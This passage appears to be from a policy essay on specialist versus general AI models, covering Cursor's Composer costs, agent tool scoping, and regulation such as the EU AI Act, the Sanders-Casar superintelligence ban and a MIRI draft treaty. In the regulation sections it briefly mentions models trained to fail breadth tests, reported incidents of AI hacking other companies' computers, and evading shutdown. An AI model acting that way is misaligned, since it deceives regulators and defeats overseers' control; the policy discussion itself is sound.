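The company behind Cursor, a popular program for writing code with AI, released its Composer 2 model in March 2026. It was initially criticized for saying little about where the model came from. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, then confirmed in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026) that Composer 2 was built on Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.5.

The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor trained Composer 2 in two phases. Cursor continued Kimi's pretraining on data that was mostly code, then used reinforcement learning on long programming tasks. Rush explains in *A technical report on Composer 2* that the training sessions imitated the real Cursor program, so the model trained with the tools it would later use. A laboratory that sells one model for thousands of purposes can't fit it so closely to any of them.

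Cursor's next model, Composer 2.5, started from the same version of Kimi, so its improvement over Composer 2 came entirely from Cursor's own training. The scores below, in per cent, are from Cursor's *Composer*. CursorBench is the company's own test.

| Test | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 61.7 | 69.3 | 69.4 | 82.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 73.7 | 79.8 | 80.5 | 77.8 |
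| CursorBench, default settings | 52.2 | 63.2 | 61.6 | 59.2 |
| CursorBench, highest settings | not given | not given | 64.8 | 64.3 |

Further training added 6 to 11 points, which brought Composer 2.5 almost level with Claude Opus 4.7 on the two public tests. On CursorBench, it beat both general models at their default settings but not at their highest. Results were similar on an independent index. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 scored 63, behind Opus 4.7 with 67 and GPT-5.5 with 65, when each model ran in its own company's coding tool at its strongest setting.

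Composer's advantage is its price. It cost an average of $0.44 per task on that index, compared with $4.14 for Opus 4.7 at its highest setting. Many programmers would accept a slightly weaker model for about a tenth of the price. But cheap models don't have to be specialists. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a general model, typically cost even less than Composer. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) argues that Claude Fable 5.2, a powerful but expensive general model, is already not worth its price for many tasks. That would favour cheap models, whether specialist or general.

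Cursor also had a defensive reason to train its own model. A specialist company that depends on a competitor for its main component can lose that component at any time, however good its product is. Much of Cursor's business was selling access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which have competing coding tools, Codex and Claude Code. SpaceX, which develops the general model Grok, bought Cursor in August 2026, and OpenAI said it would cut off Cursor's access to its models on 12 November. OpenAI later extended the deadline without announcing a new one, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026).

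Cursor took the name Grok Build on 30 November (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*). It still offers Anthropic's and Google's models alongside its own. With its new owner, it is training a much larger model from scratch, using ten times as much total computing power. That would end its reliance on Kimi, but a model of that size will almost certainly need a great deal of general text as well as code. Cursor's published comparisons stop at Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, so they don't show whether Composer 2.5 has kept up with the stronger general models that followed.

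Apex and Composer are both adapted models, and neither company has reported trying to remove their general abilities. Their success is good evidence that specialised training is worth paying for, but not that a system trained only on support tickets or only on code could compete. Composer 2.5 has about a trillion weights, and nobody has shown that training on code alone could supply what the model gained from Kimi's broad pretraining.

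Other companies are making the same choice as Fin and Cursor. Forrester lists new adapted models from Thomson Reuters for law and tax, from the insurer Travelers for assessing risks, and from Harvey, which had earlier turned to other companies' general models. Better open models and training software have made adaptation affordable for firms that could never have pretrained a model. The number of specialised models is therefore growing, and nearly all the new ones depend on general models.

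### Laboratories merge some lines and separate others

AI laboratories have repeatedly built specialised coding models and later merged them into general models or replaced them with general models. In 2021 OpenAI released Codex, a version of its general model GPT-3 trained further on public code. It withdrew Codex in 2023 and directed customers to its general chat models. OpenAI later reused the name for a coding tool, and in September 2025 it tuned a version of GPT-5 for that tool. In 2026 it brought that version's coding skills into its main line of models with GPT-5.4. DeepSeek had separate models for conversation and code until September 2024, when it merged them into DeepSeek-V2.5.

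Programming is an obvious skill to build into a general model, because a large share of customers want it and an agent that can write code can also use code to analyse data or operate other software. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that new programming models have become less common because general models from OpenAI and Anthropic, working inside Codex and Claude Code, have captured the market. A separate coding model makes sense mainly for trying out new training before adding it to the main model, or as a cheaper product.

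In biology, by contrast, OpenAI has created a separate model, GPT-Rosalind. Far fewer customers need help with drug discovery than with programming. A separate model also lets an AI developer decide who may use its most hazardous abilities, which is difficult once those abilities are in a chatbot that anyone can use.

Anthropic has divided its general models partly by risk. According to Axios' *Anthropic debuts Sonnet 5 for everyday work* (2026), the company did not deliberately train Sonnet 5 on cybersecurity tasks, and says the model is much less capable of dangerous ones than its most powerful systems. Sonnet 5 can still browse the web, plan and write software, so it isn't narrow. Ordinary customers lose little when a cheap model isn't good at attacking computers, and the company has less misuse to worry about. It therefore seems much easier for a competing company to leave one hazardous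 subject out of a model's training than to train a model on only one useful subject.

### Agents do better with fewer tools

The best commercial argument for narrowness may be about how companies deploy general models. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) introduces General AgentBench, a test made up of 496 long tasks in four domains: searching for information, programming, reasoning over long texts, and using software tools. Ten general models were tested in two settings. In the domain-specific setting, a model had only the tools for its task's domain. In the general setting, it had the tools for all four domains and had to work out from the request which ones it needed.

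All ten models had lower average scores in the general setting. These are the results for five of them:

| Model | Domain-specific setting | General setting | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60.9 | 47.1 | −22.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.4 | 45.0 | −7.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.4 | 32.4 | −27.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.3 | 30.5 | −31.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 40.9 | 37.0 | −9.5% |

GPT-5 lost nearly a quarter of its score, although its weights were the same in both settings. A company that uses an agent only for customer service therefore has a practical reason, apart from safety, to give it only customer-service tools.

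The additional tools sometimes helped. They raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on one set of difficult searches from 16.2% to 23.1%. In one case that Li and colleagues examined, a model had to identify a piece of AI software. Using ordinary web search, it found only superficial information after six rounds. When given the full set of tools, it used one that searched a catalogue of AI models directly and returned the details. A strict limit on tools would have ruled out this solution.

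These results favour scope-limited products but don't support narrow training. The models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may lose less, because the wide range of losses, from 7% to 31%, suggests that developers can improve how well models handle many tools. A developer could also have a small program read each request and give the model only the relevant tools. The customer would then have a single general assistant that works in a narrow setting on each task, and a separate narrow product would lose most of its commercial advantage.

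### How long a specialist has to repay its training

The money saved by running a specialist instead of a more expensive general model shrinks as general models get cheaper. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year.

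A real bill gives a sense of the scale. Intercom was spending $250,000 a month on GPT for a single summarisation task, according to Bronsdon (2026), in *How Intercom Cut $250K/Month by Ditching GPT for Qwen*. It then switched to an adapted version of Qwen with 14 billion weights. Suppose the bill covered five million summaries a month at 5 cents each, and that the specialist costs 1 cent per summary, the same one-fifth ratio that the company reported for Apex. (The number of summaries is invented to keep the arithmetic simple.)

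If prices stood still, the specialist would save $200,000 a month indefinitely. But suppose the general model's price falls smoothly at a monthly rate *r*, while the specialist's cost stays the same. With *g* as the general model's starting cost per task and *s* as the specialist's, the two cost the same after

$$t = \frac{\ln(g/s)}{r}$$

months. A 13-fold annual fall makes *r* about 0.214, so *t* is 1.61 / 0.214, or about seven and a half months. Up to then, the total saving for each task that the company runs per month is

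$$\frac{g - s - s\ln(g/s)}{r}$$

which is (5 − 1 − 1.61) / 0.214, or about 11.2 cents. Multiplying by five million gives roughly $560,000. The specialist is worth building only if its training, including the engineers' time, costs less than that.

Roodman and Bye found that the price of a given level of performance falls fastest when that level is new, by a factor of 75 a year. Two years later, it falls by a factor of 4.7 a year.

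| Annual fall in the general model's price | Months until costs are equal | Total saving by then |
|---|---|---|
| None | Never | $200,000 a month, without limit |
| 4.7-fold | 12.5 | $927,000 |
| 13-fold | 7.5 | $559,000 |
| 75-fold | 4.5 | $332,000 |

A specialist therefore has more time to recoup its training cost if it does a job that general models have been able to do for years than if it competes on the newest abilities. General models have long been able to summarise, and adapting a 14-billion-weight model may well cost less than any of these totals, so Intercom's decision looks sensible.

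A larger model has to handle far more tasks to recover its training cost. Synopticon Research, an unsigned and rather speculative source, estimates that Cursor spent $26 million to $35 million on additional training for Composer 2. If the savings per task were about the same as for Composer 2.5 on the independent index, where a task cost $0.44 instead of $4.14, then by the same formula Cursor would need two to three million tasks a month to recover the money before general models caught up on price. A popular coding tool could plausibly reach that volume, unlike a tool for a small branch of engineering.

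The calculation understates the specialist's savings, because its running costs would also fall as chips and software improved. But even if they fell as fast as the general model's price, the summariser would never save more than about $940,000 in total, because both bills would soon be small. A specialist that also does the job better would be worth keeping for longer. Apex's additional resolutions, for example, remain valuable even if every model becomes almost free.

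The 13-fold figure may also overstate how quickly real work gets cheaper. Roodman and Bye warn that test scores are an imperfect guide to market costs. One reader of their article pointed out that finished work also requires retries, checks and often a person's approval, and that the costs of these probably fall much more slowly. Another reader noted that AI companies are selling at a loss, so investors are paying for some of the fall. Other estimates differ widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites annual falls of about 3-fold and 25-fold for two mathematics tests.

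Weather forecasting largely avoids this problem because forecasting networks are cheap to train and no chatbot offers the same forecast. Most office work does face it. A year into the summarising example, the general model would cost about $19,000 a month and the specialist still $50,000. A company that kept the specialist because it was narrower, and therefore easier to control, would pay about $31,000 a month more than competitors using the general model.

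## Could law hold the line between narrow and general AI?

A law could remove the financial penalty for keeping AI narrow. If every company had to use a narrow summariser, none would fall $31,000 a month behind its competitors by doing so. But a regulator would have to decide which systems are narrow, and the answer depends on what the regulator measures.

Computing power is the easiest thing to measure. A standard estimate of the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a language model is

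$$C \approx 6ND$$

where *N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of tokens in the training data. Developers can work this out before training starts, so a regulator can step in before the system exists. But *C* measures only the size of the training run, and a large run can produce a narrow system. A small run can also produce a broad one, if the model learns from the answers of a much larger general model.

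Tests of breadth come closer to what "narrow" means, but they can miss abilities. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose by 37 points with different software around it, and Lee and colleagues' bilingual model retained Korean in its weights that its outputs didn't reveal. A company that wants its model to count as narrow also has a reason to make it fail tests in other subjects, and training it to refuse those tests would fool a careless examiner.

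A rule can also list dangerous abilities and apply to any system that has one, whether the system is narrow or general. This would cover a narrow system for designing pathogens, which a rule about generality would miss. But the list is hard to word. For example, a ban on AI that can deceive people might cover a good poker program, because it bluffs.

Much product-safety law goes by intended use instead. A regulator then only has to read what the seller says the product is for, but under that test the Chevrolet dealer's sales assistant would have counted as narrow. A US Senate bill, S. 2604, uses similar language, distinguishing AGI from narrow systems "designed for specific tasks in defined domains", according to its text on Congress.wiki. A company could sell a general model only to hospitals and argue that it had designed the product for medicine. The bill also includes a test of whether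 a system could match people at most cognitive tasks, which should defeat that argument for the strongest models.

### The European Union's definition

The EU's AI Act, which came into force in 2024, defines a general-purpose AI model mainly by its breadth. Such a model "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be part of many different products. The definition applies however the company sells the model, so a general-purpose model still counts as one inside a chatbot that answers only medical questions.

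The Act sets no level at which generality becomes significant. In July 2025 the European Commission, which enforces this part of the Act, published guidelines with a rough numerical test. According to SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* (2025), a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* describes 10²³ operations as roughly the computing needed to train a model with a billion weights on a large dataset. By the formula above, that dataset would contain about 17 trillion tokens. The Commission drew on eight example models with 600 million to 3.8 billion weights, trained with between 7.5 × 10²² and 6.5 × 10²³ operations. Models of this size are small by current standards, so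 the leading chatbots far exceed the threshold.

The threshold is only indicative, and the guidelines include examples of models that exceed it and still don't count. A model that only transcribes speech doesn't count, even though it generates text, because it can't competently do anything else. Large models that only play chess or forecast the weather don't count either. A model's actual breadth therefore overrides the threshold, which seems right but leaves the difficult cases to judgement. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the guidelines are not binding, each case needs its own assessment, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

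The number may also change. The Commission's consultation draft had put it at 10²², ten times lower, and Orrick, in *EU Commission* (2025), expects the guidelines to keep changing as the technology does.

The consequences of counting as general-purpose are fairly mild. The European Commission explains that providers must give information to companies that build on their models and have a policy for complying with copyright law. If training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that the model is as capable as the most advanced ones and poses "systemic risk". Its provider must also assess and reduce risks such as loss of control. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models began in August 2026. Still, the duties only make these models somewhat more expensive to provide, and few companies would give up a general model to avoid them.

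The rule for modified models has a larger gap. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third as much computing as the original training. This spares ordinary companies a lot of paperwork. But restoring an ability that unlearning has hidden takes far less computing, so somebody could undo the safeguard without taking on a provider's duties.

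### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

A bill in the US Congress goes much further. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it on 23 September 2026, after several AI companies had acknowledged losing control of their systems. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office, mentions incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in which AI hacked into other companies' computers.

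*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence as a system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or one that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The word "match" lowers the bar from superintelligence to something like AGI. The first definition also includes systems that somebody could easily modify to reach that level. This addresses a weakness in tests of breadth, because a general model trained to hide its other skills would still count.

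The bill would ban such systems permanently and pause other advanced AI until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). The department would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as evading a shutdown command. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

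Stockfish and AlphaFold are well outside both definitions. The sponsors mention no exemption for narrow systems in their summary. But according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI, and he spoke hopefully of "medical breakthroughs".

A separate ban on "precursor" traits could still reach narrow systems. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) explains that the bill lists six precursors, defined as characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of them, including inside a company. The first is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Others are the abilities to get round restrictions and hack into computers, help design nuclear, chemical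 or biological weapons, deceive people, and modify the system's own functions. A system that only writes software or designs molecules might therefore be illegal, while a weather model would be allowed. The precursor ban matches the dangers of different domains much better than a test of generality would.

Reason objects that the ban would outlaw AI that people already use. The magazine is libertarian and hostile to most regulation, but its argument relies on the sponsors' own description of today's models. When Sanders and Casar introduced the bill, they said these models "can automate research to build smarter AI", which is almost word for word the first trait on their list. A court might decide that the trait means automating all of AI research, which Epoch AI's tests suggest the models it studied can't do. On the broadest reading, however, the ban would cover even the simple programs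 developers have long used to search for good training settings.

The criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. This could be hard on developers, who may not know everything a model can do. The risk of prosecution might make them more careful, or it might discourage them from testing for abilities they would rather not find.

Some people who want tougher regulation also oppose the bill. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, supports an AI agency and thinks a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for years, but he rejects a permanent ban that only one country adopts.

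The bill has not become law. Cappelletti thought it unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, and it will lapse if that Congress ends in January 2027 without passing it. In November Casar proposed a "skinny bill" for the new Congress, covering only recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs and builds better AI. That could leave most uses of general models unaffected, but Congress would have to define recursive self-improvement, a term the original bill uses once without defining. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reports a similar bill in Britain.

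### Three systems under four rules

The American company EvolutionaryScale used just over 10²⁴ operations to train ESM3, a model for designing proteins. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano, after tuning for programming contests, is a much smaller adapted model. If it uses 3 billion of its 30 billion weights for each token and learned from 25 trillion tokens, its pretraining took about 4.5 × 10²³ operations by the formula. A leading general chatbot that a company limits to medicine with instructions and filters probably took well over 10²⁵.

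The table shows how a regulator might classify them under each kind of rule. The computing rule here uses only the EU's 10²³ threshold, and the list of traits comes from the US bill.

| Rule | ESM3 | Contest-tuned Nano | Chatbot limited to medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | General | General | General |
| Tested breadth | Narrow | Probably general | General if the regulator tests the model, narrow if it tests the product |
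| Listed traits | Banned if it helps design weapons | Banned if it can hack or automate AI research | Banned if the regulator counts the underlying model's abilities |
| Intended use | Narrow | Narrow | Narrow |

These systems all count as general under a rule based on computation alone and as narrow under one based on intended use, so neither rule can separate them. The EU's combination of rules works better. Under it, ESM3 shouldn't count as general-purpose because it produces proteins rather than language or pictures, but Nano and the medical chatbot should. An engineer would classify them the same way, since Nano and the chatbot are both built on broad pretraining.

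However, labeling a protein model correctly doesn't stop people from misusing it. The AI Act also exempts systems built solely for scientific research. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report most models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but it lowered the threshold to 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. ESM3 exceeded that lower threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but setting a lower threshold for hazardous subjects is still better than treating narrowness as proof of safety.

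### Computing caps, liability and a draft treaty

Aguirre wants hard caps on the computing used to train AI, which would limit how capable a system can become, and on the computing used to run it, which would limit how fast it can work. In Keep The Future Human, he argues that many superhuman narrow systems, including those for games and scientific prediction, would fit comfortably under such caps.

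Weather forecasting supports his argument. Google DeepMind's GenCast took 160 chip-days to train. Even if every chip had performed 500 trillion operations a second without pause, the total would be about 7 × 10²¹ operations, less than a tenth of the EU's threshold.

A fixed cap gets weaker as training methods improve, though. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁷ operations today would take 10²⁵ in about four and a half years. Governments could keep lowering the cap to compensate, but a lower cap will catch a larger number of narrow systems.

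A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that wants to prevent superintelligence, has this problem. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. ESM3 is slightly over this limit. The draft therefore allows exceptions for activities that the treaty's officials consider safe, such as work on self-driving vehicles and medical technology. Those officials would have to judge whether a system was narrow, which the computing cap was supposed to make unnecessary. However, they would have to do this only for the largest systems, and most narrow systems are much smaller.

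Aguirre would also make developers strictly liable for the autonomous, general and highly intelligent systems he most fears. Victims could then claim compensation without proving negligence. A safe harbour would protect developers of more limited systems from this liability.

Liability could make general models more expensive without forbidding them. If it led developers to raise their prices enough, narrow systems would become the cheaper choice. A court would also have an advantage over a regulator, because it would judge a system after the harm and could examine what the system had done.

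But liability works poorly for the largest harms. No company could pay for a pandemic, so liability has a limited effect on a company willing to risk bankruptcy. Developers would also need to know in advance whether the safe harbour covered them. If it depended on how narrow a system was, they would need a definition at least as clear as the EU's.

### Who could enforce the line

Governments would find the most powerful systems easiest to watch, because few companies can afford the largest training runs and, as Aguirre points out, only a handful make the specialised chips. Governments could track these chips through the existing supply chain and require chipmakers to build limits into the hardware, much as phone makers build in security features.

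Counting a chip's operations doesn't reveal what they are for, however. Most of the computing in both weather and language networks is multiplying large tables of numbers. Governments could therefore use the chips to enforce a cap on the size of a training run, but they would need other evidence to confine a system to one domain.

A law could define narrow AI by its training data. If an inspector confirms that a network has learned only from weather records, the inspector doesn't need to test whether it can write a persuasive letter or break into a computer. Checking the data is much more reliable than searching a finished model for abilities it isn't supposed to have, but it works only for domain-trained systems. Adapted models such as Fin's Apex and Cursor's Composer began with general pretraining, so a law that required narrow training data would ban most of the specialists that companies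 now sell.

Open-weight models are harder still to control, because adapting one takes far less computing than training it did. A cap that stops a small company from pretraining a large model won't stop it from downloading one and adding the abilities it wants. Keep The Future Human warns that people can probably remove any safeguards built into such models, and calls for strong restrictions on what developers may publish. The EU is less strict, and exempts open-source models from some duties unless they pose systemic risk. Neither approach can recall copies already downloaded, so a new law would affect future models much more than existing ones.

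Rivalry between countries may be the largest obstacle. In September 2026 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and described AI development as a race with China that one side would win. A government that thinks this way will regard any limit on its own companies as helping the other side. Casar acknowledged that some people in the technology industry oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. His bill would direct the US government to seek such an agreement and to use export controls against superintelligence abroad.

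Roll Call also quotes Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, who wants an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". Inspectors could roughly estimate how much training each country was doing by visiting data centres and counting chips. To confirm that a large training run was for weather or medicine, they would have to see the data and the code, which companies and armies are much less willing to show to a rival. Countries are therefore more likely to agree to limit the size of AI systems than to restrict them to particular domains.
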